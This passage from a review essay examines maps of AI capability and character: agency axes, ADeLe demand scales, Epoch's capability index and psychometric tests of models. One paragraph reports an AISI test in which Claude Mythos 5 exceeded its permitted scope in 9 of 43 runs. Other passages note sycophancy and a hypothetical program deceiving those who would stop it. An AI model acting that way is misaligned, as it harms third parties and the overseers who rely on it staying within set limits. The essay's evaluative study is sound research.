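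These maps only rank systems along each axis, so the gaps on them have no width. Agency scores of 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 would mean the same as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A ranking is enough to support the claim that every animal on a map has more agency than every AI program. Solé and colleagues could defend a claim of that kind, but not their statement that the gap along the agency axis is "large".

Their reading of the empty regions is also hard to prove wrong. They describe the voids on the basal map both as the result of constraints and as openings for engineers, so their account fits whether a region stays empty or someone fills it. Language models filled one region of the human–AI map by combining high cognitive complexity with rich conversation, which no AI system had done for most of the history of computing. Someone who drew the map in 2017 could not have told from it whether that region was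 closed or just not yet occupied.

### Why AI scores low on agency

The main finding about AI comes from the neural map, where artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. By agency, Solé and colleagues mean the capacity of a system to regulate its interactions with its environment so as to maintain itself as an organised entity. They also give a formula. V(x, E) is the system's viability, or how far a system in state x and environment E is from breakdown, such as running out of energy or suffering irreversible damage. The system's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Expected viability over a period T is then

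J(π) = E_π [ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ]

where E_π is the average over everything that could happen under that policy. Agency is the sensitivity of this quantity to the policy:

A = |∂J/∂π|

If acting differently would greatly change the system's prospects of survival, its agency is high. If it would change nothing, its agency is zero.

A bacterium that swims away from food may starve, so its behaviour matters a great deal to its survival. A chatbot that gives a bad answer goes on existing, because its developer has copies. Solé and colleagues themselves say that people can copy, pause, reset or restart artificial systems without intrinsic loss. The low score therefore follows from the definition and the existence of backups. A program could pursue a goal for days, find ways round every obstacle and deceive anyone who tried to stop it, and still score close to zero as long as a copy survived.

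The reverse is also true. Suppose a program answers ten arithmetic questions, one a minute, and its owner deletes the only copy as soon as it gets one wrong. Let its viability, V, be 1 for each minute it survives and 0 after deletion. If it answers each question correctly with probability p, its expected total viability is p + p² + … + p¹⁰. If the owner instead restores it from a backup after every mistake, its total viability is always 10.

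| Chance of a correct answer | Expected viability, only copy | Expected viability, with backup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 10 |

When there is only one copy of the program, its survival depends heavily on its answers. At 90% accuracy, each extra percentage point adds about 0.3 minutes to its expected lifetime, so the program has a good deal of agency by this definition, even though it does nothing but arithmetic. If there is a backup, the same program giving the same answers has no agency, only because its owner responds differently to a mistake.

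Solé and colleagues could object that the program does not act in order to survive. Their verbal definition seems to require this, and they complain that people impose objectives on artificial systems from outside. However, their formula has no term for a system's purpose. If agency depends on purpose, the axis needs a way to measure it, and we don't yet know where AI systems would then fall. Alternatively, they could accept the result and say that agency depends on a system's circumstances as well as the system itself. That is consistent, but then the gap reflects how people store software more than any limit on artificial minds, and a company could narrow it by deleting its backups.

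The view also depends heavily on what counts as viability. Solé and colleagues say that the homeostat, an early machine built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, embodied a formal notion of agency. It kept itself stable by reconfiguring itself at random whenever it left a set range. Yet its owner could switch it off and on again without loss. The homeostat seems to qualify because viability here means staying within the range. By the same standard, a program that writes software could count as viable as long as its code passes its tests.

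The formula also has technical problems. Doubling every value of V doubles A, so comparing a bacterium with a robot requires a rule that puts both on the same scale. Solé and colleagues give no such rule and do not calculate A for any system on the map. A slope can also mislead as a measure of how much choices matter. Suppose an animal's whole policy is how much it eats, and its viability peaks smoothly at 5 units a day. The slope at the peak is zero, so by this formula an animal that eats the right amount has no agency, while a half-starved one has some. Using the difference in J between the best and worst policies would fix this, but the arithmetic program would then score 10 with a single copy and 0 with a backup, so the larger problem would remain.

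The 2017 map put AI in a similar position, but this only weakly supports the finding because Ricard Solé is an author of both papers, and both define the relevant axis partly by self-preservation.

### Turning a gap into a forecast

A recent map of body shapes, which Solé and colleagues cite, is easier to test. In *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026), Dera, Nardin and colleagues reduced images of organisms to silhouettes and stick-like skeletons, then measured how dense and how uneven each one was. They compared 944 specimens from 839 living species, including at least one species from each phylum on their list, with 15,389 artificial shapes. The organisms occupied about 0.04% of the space the artificial shapes covered. This percentage depends on which artificial shapes the researchers generated, and they acknowledge that other methods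 could extend the space.

Their explanations for the empty regions are specific enough to be tested. They say that rounded bodies several metres long are rare because they would collapse under their own weight. If so, such bodies should survive in water, which supports them, and they are found there. The data also showed that the variety of shapes was greatest among organisms about a tenth of a millimetre long. Biologists had expected little diversity at that size, because surface tension gives way to gravity and viscosity around there, which should make stable shapes hard to maintain.

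To make this kind of forecast about minds, researchers would have to fix the axes and scoring rules before placing anything on the map. Otherwise they could adjust a definition until the systems fell where they expected. They would also need a sampling rule, such as including every AI system above a certain size released in a given year. Solé and colleagues instead chose representative examples. A hand-picked set can leave gaps where nobody looked, just as Raup's few Paleozoic genera gave a poor picture of early ammonoids.

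Even a complete sample would show some clustering without any constraint, because relatives tend to resemble each other. A single order accounted for about 64% of the Paleozoic ammonoid genera. *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*, an introduction to Raup's paper, suggests instead that evolution would fill the space more or less evenly if it could explore freely. Many language models are also close relatives, since developers train them by similar methods on similar text, so a cluster of them is not evidence that other designs would fail.

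A forecast also has to name the constraint, so that people know what would remove it. Solé and colleagues suggest a possible constraint when they question whether artificial agents can become as complex as natural ones without development, the process by which an embryo becomes an animal. A forecast based on this might be that machines that grow and repair their own bodies will combine high computation with high agency before any machine built in its final form does. If there were an agreed way to score agency, a machine built in its final form that combined the two first would refute the forecast.

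Solé and colleagues would probably reply that they weren't trying to make forecasts. They describe their first two maps as "primarily comparative" and say that the first goal of the third is "taxonomic and descriptive". They also hope that the maps will guide people who combine living and artificial parts. Such hybrids can be informative. In one example that Solé and colleagues give, José Halloy and colleagues put robots among cockroaches, which treated them as members of the group. The robots could change the group's decisions even when outnumbered. Because the researchers controlled the robots' behavior, they could test what causes a group to settle on a choice.

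Halloy's team published that experiment in 2007, so it does not show that these maps lead to better designs, though future experiments might. An engineer can use a map this way without explaining its gaps, by trying an empty region and seeing whether anything works there. But Solé and colleagues also claim that the gaps are not accidental, and comparing systems by judgement is not enough to support a claim about causes.

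## The view that a map must be built from test results, and how well such maps forecast performance

José Hernández-Orallo and others who design tests for AI systems think a system's position on a map means something only if someone has measured it and it predicts how the system will do on tasks it has not yet tried. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published a set of AI capability scales for which experts assigned the levels. The ADeLe Team, which includes Hernández-Orallo, grants that this approach is simpler and can help policymakers, but argues that levels computed from models' actual answers are much more robust.

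Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not accept an average test score as a position on a map, although it is also a measurement. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, scored 79.8% on a well-known maths competition, and that average gives the same estimated chance of a correct answer on the easiest question as on the hardest. The average also changes with the choice of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly, but its average would fall below 40% if the testers filled the set with copies of the hardest ones, even though the model would be no worse at science. The group reserves the word "ability" for a quantity that stays the same when the mix of questions changes, and measures it by how demanding a question has to be before the model fails half the time.

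### How ADeLe places a model

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), the map that gave the team its name. *Nature* published the final version of the paper in 2026.

The researchers began with 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, a mistake is more likely in a question with ten easy sums than in a question with one, although the arithmetic is no harder. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three sample questions for every level.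 A nineteenth measure is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so it rated questions that it had to answer itself. This seems to have mattered little, since Zhou and colleagues could predict GPT-4o's successes almost as well when they used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead.

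It is less clear what a level means. The researchers say a question is at level 4 if one would have to ask about 10,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one would get it right, which means about 3 people in 10,000 can answer it. But they also suggest that a well-known puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In the puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Most children can answer that by the age of five, so it is safer to read the levels as ratings against a written guide than as counts of people.

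Once the questions were rated, the researchers ran each model on all of them and drew 18 success curves per model. The level 3 point on the natural science curve, for example, uses only questions that demand level 3 in natural science and no more than level 3 in anything else. This keeps a hard logic problem that mentions chemistry from lowering the model's natural science score. For Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 questions passed the natural science filter. Its success rate fell as the level rose, and the fitted curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, so its natural science ability is 4.3. The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile, which is its position on the map. Unlike a position from principal component analysis, this position does not depend on which other models are in the study.

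The profiles show patterns that an average score would hide. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic, quantities and understanding other minds. However, only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds.

The positions of the strongest models are the least certain. These models succeeded much of the time even at level 5, so their curves never fell to 50% within the range of the questions. To extend the curves, the researchers added an imaginary point at level 20, where they assumed every model would fail, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate of 7 depends heavily on that assumption, whereas one of 4.3 comes mostly from the model's actual answers.

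The ratings also show that a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with what their questions demand, and found no overlap for nine of them. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning but also requires considerable competence in several other areas. The comparison depends on GPT-4o's ratings and on how wide a spread of demand levels a benchmark needs to count as measuring an ability. Still, it gives reason to doubt an axis labelled "reasoning" only because the benchmarks behind it have that word in their titles.

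### From a position to a prediction

The simplest way to use an ability is to subtract the demand from it and put the difference through a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A level 3 question is 1.3 below that, which gives the model a 79% chance of success, while a level 5 question is 0.7 above it, which gives a 33% chance. The model's actual average on the level 5 questions was below 40%, which is consistent with the forecast, but those questions were also used to estimate its ability.

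Most questions make several demands at once. Suppose the level 3 science question also needs logical reasoning at level 4, and the model's ability there is only 3. Its chance of meeting the logic demand alone is then 27%. Knowing the science can't make up for a failure of logic, so a plain average of the two chances, 53%, seems too high as a prediction. The best rule that Zhou and colleagues tried raises each chance to the power 0.25, averages the results and raises that average to the fourth power, which gives 48% here. The full formula combines all 18 chances and the chance of a lucky guess in the same way.

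The paper's main predictor is instead a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a question's demand for logic is above 3. The researchers trained a separate forest for each model on the demand levels of thousands of questions and whether the model got them right. The forest uses a question's 19 demand levels to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly. It can detect patterns that the formula misses, such as a model doing well on long questions and on hard maths but badly on questions that combine the two.

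The forest learns directly from the model's record of right and wrong answers, not from the ability profile, which is a separate summary of the same record. Good predictions from the forest are therefore evidence that the 18 scales describe questions well, but only indirect evidence that 18 numbers are enough to describe a model.

### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues score their predictors by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. A predictor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, suppose a predictor gave chances of 90% and 60% to two questions that the model got right, and 70% and 20% to two that it got wrong. There are four ways to pair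 a success with a failure, and the predictor ranked the success higher in three of them (all but the 60% success and the 70% failure), so its AUROC is 0.75.

The forest scored 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.853 for o1 on new questions from tasks in its training data, and 0.851 and 0.809 on tasks that were held out entirely.

An AUROC is easily mistaken for a percentage of correct predictions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but that figure seems to be the AUROC for familiar tasks. The two measures can differ widely. Since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

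Holding back a whole benchmark is a harder test, because a new benchmark often differs from the old ones in subject, format and difficulty. GPT-4o's figure fell only to 0.826, but o1's fell to 0.710. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more capable ones, together with the results of some simpler methods.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
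|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only length, unusualness and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels had no advantage in AUROC over a small language model trained to read each question and predict the result. But training a forest on the demand levels took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The forest's probabilities were also better calibrated. When a predictor gives questions a 70% chance of success, the model being tested should succeed on about 70% of them. The forest was off by about 1 percentage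 point on average, compared with 4 for the language model.

The advantage of demand levels over word vectors grew as the questions became less familiar. Predictions based on word vectors were worse than chance on unseen benchmarks, probably because they relied on links between topic and success that held in the old benchmarks but not in the new ones. Demand levels describe what a question requires, which carries over better from one benchmark to another.

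### What the eighteen scales add

Outperforming the average score in the table's last row is no achievement at this task, because the average gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly and so cannot rank them. Model size cannot rank them either, because it is the same for every question a model answers.

A single difficulty rating comes much closer to matching the full set of scales. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, predictions from this rating scored 0.70, and predictions from the full set scored 0.75. For three of the four DeepSeek models in the study, the single rating did about as well as the full set or slightly better. Much of the map's predictive power therefore comes from the fact that models fail on hard questions, and the separate scales add a moderate amount.

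Six of the 19 numbers were enough to score 0.74 on unseen benchmarks. The most useful one overall was the demand for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, followed by guessability. On familiar tasks, length, unusualness and guessability, none of which is an ability, were enough to score 0.74. The researchers take this as a sign that designers often make benchmarks harder or easier in ways unrelated to what they mean to test.

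The formula that does use a model's position scored 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.734 for o1, with an average of 0.76, which is respectable for a rule with almost nothing to train. But its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points, and the researchers give one figure per model, without separate results for unseen tasks. The evidence that ability profiles forecast success on such tasks is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the demand levels.

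Zhou and colleagues say the results were weaker on reasoning models such as o1 because too few questions were hard enough to make these models fail, and because the 20 benchmarks left many combinations of demands untested. They expect that a battery with better coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar ones.

The question has become more important because models have improved a great deal since o1, which dates from late 2024. The ADeLe Team acknowledges this and has asked other researchers to help write harder levels. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 also shows gains over models without step-by-step reasoning, and that its performance also declines as demands rise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand levels to estimate, before a model has generated its answer, the risk that it will fail. But the battery consists of written questions,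 many of them from exams. More than a third come from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, according to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. Hardly any involve the long tasks with tools that people now give to AI agents.

### One number for every model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts every model on a single scale to make them comparable. Tests that were hard two years ago are now too easy to tell the best models apart, and people rarely run old models on new tests, so two models have often taken none of the same tests.

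They solved it by estimating the models and the benchmarks together:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is the same logistic curve as before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If models X and Y took one test, and Y and Z took another, Y's scores link the two tests, so X can be compared with Z. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has no natural zero, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0. They also set its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the formula gives them WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

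In a check that held back a tenth of the scores at a time, the formula's predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in those scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is a good result for a formula that uses one number per model. But every model in the data had scores on at least four benchmarks, so the check mostly filled in gaps between known results. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% did just as well as the S-shaped curve, so the result isn't evidence for the S-shaped curve in particular.

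Some of the errors form a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image-based test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. With a single scale, a model that is ahead on one benchmark should be ahead on all of them, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues interpret these errors as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. Other Epoch researchers found a second axis, nicknamed "Claudiness", that fits this interpretation.

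A more demanding test used a result from outside the 38 benchmarks. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person if the model can complete such tasks at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues took the models with known time horizons, used about 60% of them to work out how capability relates to time horizon, and predicted the rest. The relation they found is

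time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 3 hours for GPT-5. They report an R² of 0.85. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and it is negative if the prediction is worse than guessing the average every time.

They ran the same test with single benchmarks in place of the capability score. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had too few models in common with METR's data, and the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. Six benchmarks had a higher R² than the capability score, including a hard maths test at 0.97, but each covered 13 models or fewer, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which is odd because both it and most of METR's tasks involve software.

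The combined scale therefore predicts time horizons better than a typical benchmark does. Release date would have been a harder baseline to beat, since capability scores and time horizons have both risen steadily for years. To show that a model's position on the scale adds information beyond its release date, one would have to compare models released at about the same time.

Ho and colleagues agree that one number can't fully describe a model and suggest a version with several dimensions. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks and has separate scores for software engineering and maths alongside the general score.

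### A map without right answers

ADeLe and Epoch's index both need questions with known answers. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, instead place each model by the probabilities it assigns to existing texts. A text's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each word, given the words before it. The sum is closer to zero when the model assigned the text a higher probability. A model's position is the list of its log-likelihoods on a fixed set of texts.

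Here are invented figures for three models and three texts.

| Model | News story | Recipe | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −120 | −90 |
| B | −102 | −119 | −91 |
| C | −130 | −110 | −125 |

The straight-line distance between models A and B is 2.4, and between A and C it is 47. A and B are good at predicting the same things, so B may well be a slightly modified copy of A. C is worse at predicting news and code but better at predicting recipes, which suggests that its developers trained it on different text.

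This kind of map doesn't require anyone to choose abilities or write rubrics, and its distances have a definite meaning. It can include models without post-training, since they never have to follow an instruction. But building the map requires access to the models' probabilities, which the companies behind many leading chatbots don't fully provide. The distances also depend on the texts used, so a collection with a hundred recipes for every news story would place models mainly by how well they predict recipes.

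The distances most directly predict how differently two models will treat more text of the same sort. Predicting test scores from them takes another step, and success at that step could be misleading because thousands of public models are modified copies of a few originals. If a researcher holds back one copy and predicts its scores from its neighbours on the map, the forecast will probably be good, but knowing only which original it was copied from might work just as well. A fair test would hold back every descendant of one original at the same time.

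### Models that nobody has tested

None of these maps can place a new model until somebody has tested it. ADeLe needs the model's answers to thousands of questions (6,179 even in its shortened version), and Epoch's index needs several benchmark scores. Most of the successes so far are therefore interpolation, which estimates a model's missing result from many of its other results. This can still help a company that has tested a chatbot thoroughly decide which requests to trust it with. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictions to send each question to the most suitable model, or to turn down questions that a model would probably get wrong. But a forecast of what next year's models will be able to do has to start from something other than their own test results.

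Size is the obvious first predictor of a model's performance. It works quite well within a family of models that a developer has trained in the same way, but it can fail badly across families. In the ADeLe study, models in the Llama family with 1, 3, 11, 90 and 405 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) answered 22%, 38%, 46%, 65% and 68% of the questions correctly.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | Correct answers |
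|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 175 | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 75% |

Davinci-002 is an older model without post-training, and it often repeated a question instead of answering it. The two DeepSeek models learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger model's outputs. These differences in training mattered more than very large differences in size.

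In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined model families by reducing the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to positions in a space with only a few dimensions. Within a family, position changes steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability, but models at the same position perform about equally well, whatever their family. One can therefore estimate the position of a planned larger model in a known family from its training compute, and estimate its scores from that position.

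Ruan and colleagues applied this method to abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly once models reached a certain size. Suppose three small models, evenly spaced along the map's main axis, score 2%, 5% and 12% on some task. A big rise is hard to foresee from these scores, but in log-odds they are −3.9, −2.9 and −2.0, which is almost a straight line. Continuing the line for two more steps gives scores of 26% and 48%. They report that several supposedly sudden abilities follow a smooth curve of this kind, and that small models are enough to predict them. The method's weakness is that it relies on low starting scores. On a test with 100 questions, 2% is two correct answers, so one lucky guess would shift the whole line.

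They also used the scores of models such as GPT-4 on simpler tests that involve no actions to predict how well the models would do as agents, on tasks that require a series of actions. GPT-4 already had a position on the map, so this was not a forecast about an untested model, but it did more than fill in a missing score, because it predicted performance on a different kind of task. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method predicts average scores only on benchmarks already in the analysis, and that it can predict a new model's scores only if the model's family is in the analysis too.

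Such forecasts can be wrong for a new family of models because training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, although their estimates for different families range from no fall to fiftyfold. By their central estimates, ten times as much computing power raises a model's capability by about 0.39 units, and a year of better methods raises it by about 0.3 units with no extra computing power. A forecast based only on the computing power used to train a model two years from now would therefore be about 0.6 units too low, which is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

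The remaining option is to extend the trend. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best available model had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This forecast needs no information about any future model, but it covers only whichever model turns out to be best. They tested it by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low, and including older data made the shortfall larger. They had deliberately chosen a difficult starting date, just before OpenAI released o1. All the models that set new records after that were reasoning models, and nobody could have told from the positions of earlier models that a new way of training was about to arrive.

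## Maps of character and whether they forecast conduct

An ability forecast estimates whether a model would succeed at a task if it tried. It does not predict which option the model will choose when it has several, such as finishing a job slowly within its permissions or quickly by going outside them. That choice depends on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for both ability and propensity. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* separates capability tests, which measure what models can do, from alignment tests, which must determine whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance.

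A security test that AISI ran in July 2026 shows how much a model's conduct can vary while its abilities stay the same. AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. A perfect profile of the model's abilities, which were the same in all 43 runs, would have shown that it was capable of such actions but not how often to expect them.

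Conduct is also harder to predict than ability because its test cases have no clear order of difficulty. A model that solves hard maths problems will usually solve easy ones, and ADeLe's forecasts rely on this. But a model that flatters the author of a bad poem may be blunt about a bad business plan, and nobody can say in advance which case is "harder". The conduct that matters most may also be rare. If a model exceeds its permissions in one run out of 100, there is a 65% chance that it won't do so in 43 test runs. Testers would therefore like a quick measurement of a model's character that predicts how it will behave in situations they haven't tried.

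### Asking models about themselves

Psychologists use questionnaires to place people on a map of character. The best-known map, the Big Five, has five axes: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate how well statements describe them, and the ratings add up to a position on each axis. These positions only weakly predict particular actions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research in which people's self-reports and their measured behaviour correlated at between about 0 and 0.20 in areas such as self-control and risk preference. At 0.20, self-reports account for only 4% of the variation in behaviour.

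Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether language models do any better. They gave six small models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (controlling impulses and keeping to goals), both before and after post-training. Each model answered every question 27 times under varying instructions and settings. After post-training, the models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less on five of the six traits. The traits also correlated much as they do in people. For example, higher conscientiousness went with higher self-regulation, and higher neuroticism with lower self-regulation. Based on the questionnaires alone, post-training seems to give a model a stable personality.

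Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would earn points and others lose them. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion, and recorded whether it switched sides. They measured honesty by comparing the model's confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed them. They measured social bias by checking whether the model paired names from one social group with good words and names from another with bad ones.

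Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links ran in the human direction, but it was the only model whose result was distinguishable from chance.

More links were significant than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the answers were not pure noise. A trait could also forecast conduct while working differently in machines than in people. For example, it would be useful to know if models that call themselves agreeable reliably gave way to users less often. But such a forecast requires the link to hold across models, and most of the links Han and colleagues found changed with the trait, the task and the model family.

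Instructing models to show a trait changed their self-ratings more reliably than their behavior. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves far more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to users changed little and inconsistently. Models told to show self-regulation rated themselves as more self-regulated but did not reliably take fewer risks in the card game. Someone who checked these personas only with a questionnaire would have concluded that the instructions had worked.

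The questionnaires are part of the problem. *ActTraitBench* (2026) describes earlier findings that models often agree with contradictory statements, so a high score may partly reflect a tendency to agree.

### More specific questions

One objection is that the Big Five was a poor choice of questionnaire, because it describes people across all situations and predicts particular actions weakly even in people. Several of the same researchers addressed this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), using the theory of planned behaviour, which concerns attitudes and intentions towards one specific action. For example, a model might be asked how carefully it intends to turn over cards in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

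The researchers tested 11 models on the card game, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They ran each model under about 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and checked whether runs with stronger stated intentions or attitudes also showed more of the matching behaviour. They did this with the questionnaire and task in the same conversation, and again with them in separate conversations. In the table, a positive correlation means that behaviour tended to match the stated intentions or attitudes. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour under the same settings matched between the two arrangements.

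| Task | Statement and behaviour, same conversation | Statement and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation without the bias task was 0.40, which is within the range for people. The Big Five again predicted almost nothing. The results from separate conversations matter more for forecasting, because users don't normally give a model a questionnaire before asking it for help. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still mostly acted in line with what they had said. The largest Qwen model's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

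The models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly consistent between the two arrangements, but their sycophantic behaviour did not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that when both parts took place in one conversation, the model was still processing its questionnaire answers, and they influenced what it did next. A fixed position on a map cannot forecast behaviour that depends so heavily on the surrounding text.

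Models behaved most consistently on the bias task, but their answers were also the most misleading there. In runs where a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, it produced more stereotyped pairings, so someone who took the answers at face value would have forecast the opposite of what happened. The researchers expected this negative correlation, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A dependable negative correlation is still useful to a forecaster who knows about it.

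These correlations compare one model with itself under different settings. A map of several models has to predict the differences between them, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether self-descriptions can predict those differences. To avoid borrowing traits from human psychology, Contreras wrote 300 items about habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five axes: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The map did very well on the usual internal checks, as the same axes appeared in both halves of the data and most of them remained when Contreras left out any one developer's models.

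The 25 models then answered 20 everyday requests five times each, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these, and three AI judges rated all of them. People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with so few models this could be chance, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

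Contreras had also written some items as scenarios with four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements, even where both targeted the same habit. A model's position on the map therefore depended on the format of the questions, and the internal checks had shown no sign of this.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared language models' statements about good advice with the advice they gave. They reworded 155 questionnaire statements as principles for advising people and turned them into 2,262 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this scenario preferred waiting, but the chatbot Grok 4 recommended booking.

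To compare self-ratings with behaviour, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios that divided people, because a model might depart from its usual tendency when one answer is obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is a loose comparison, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale need not correspond to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that ranking the models by their self-ratings on a trait often gave a different order from ranking them by their behaviour.

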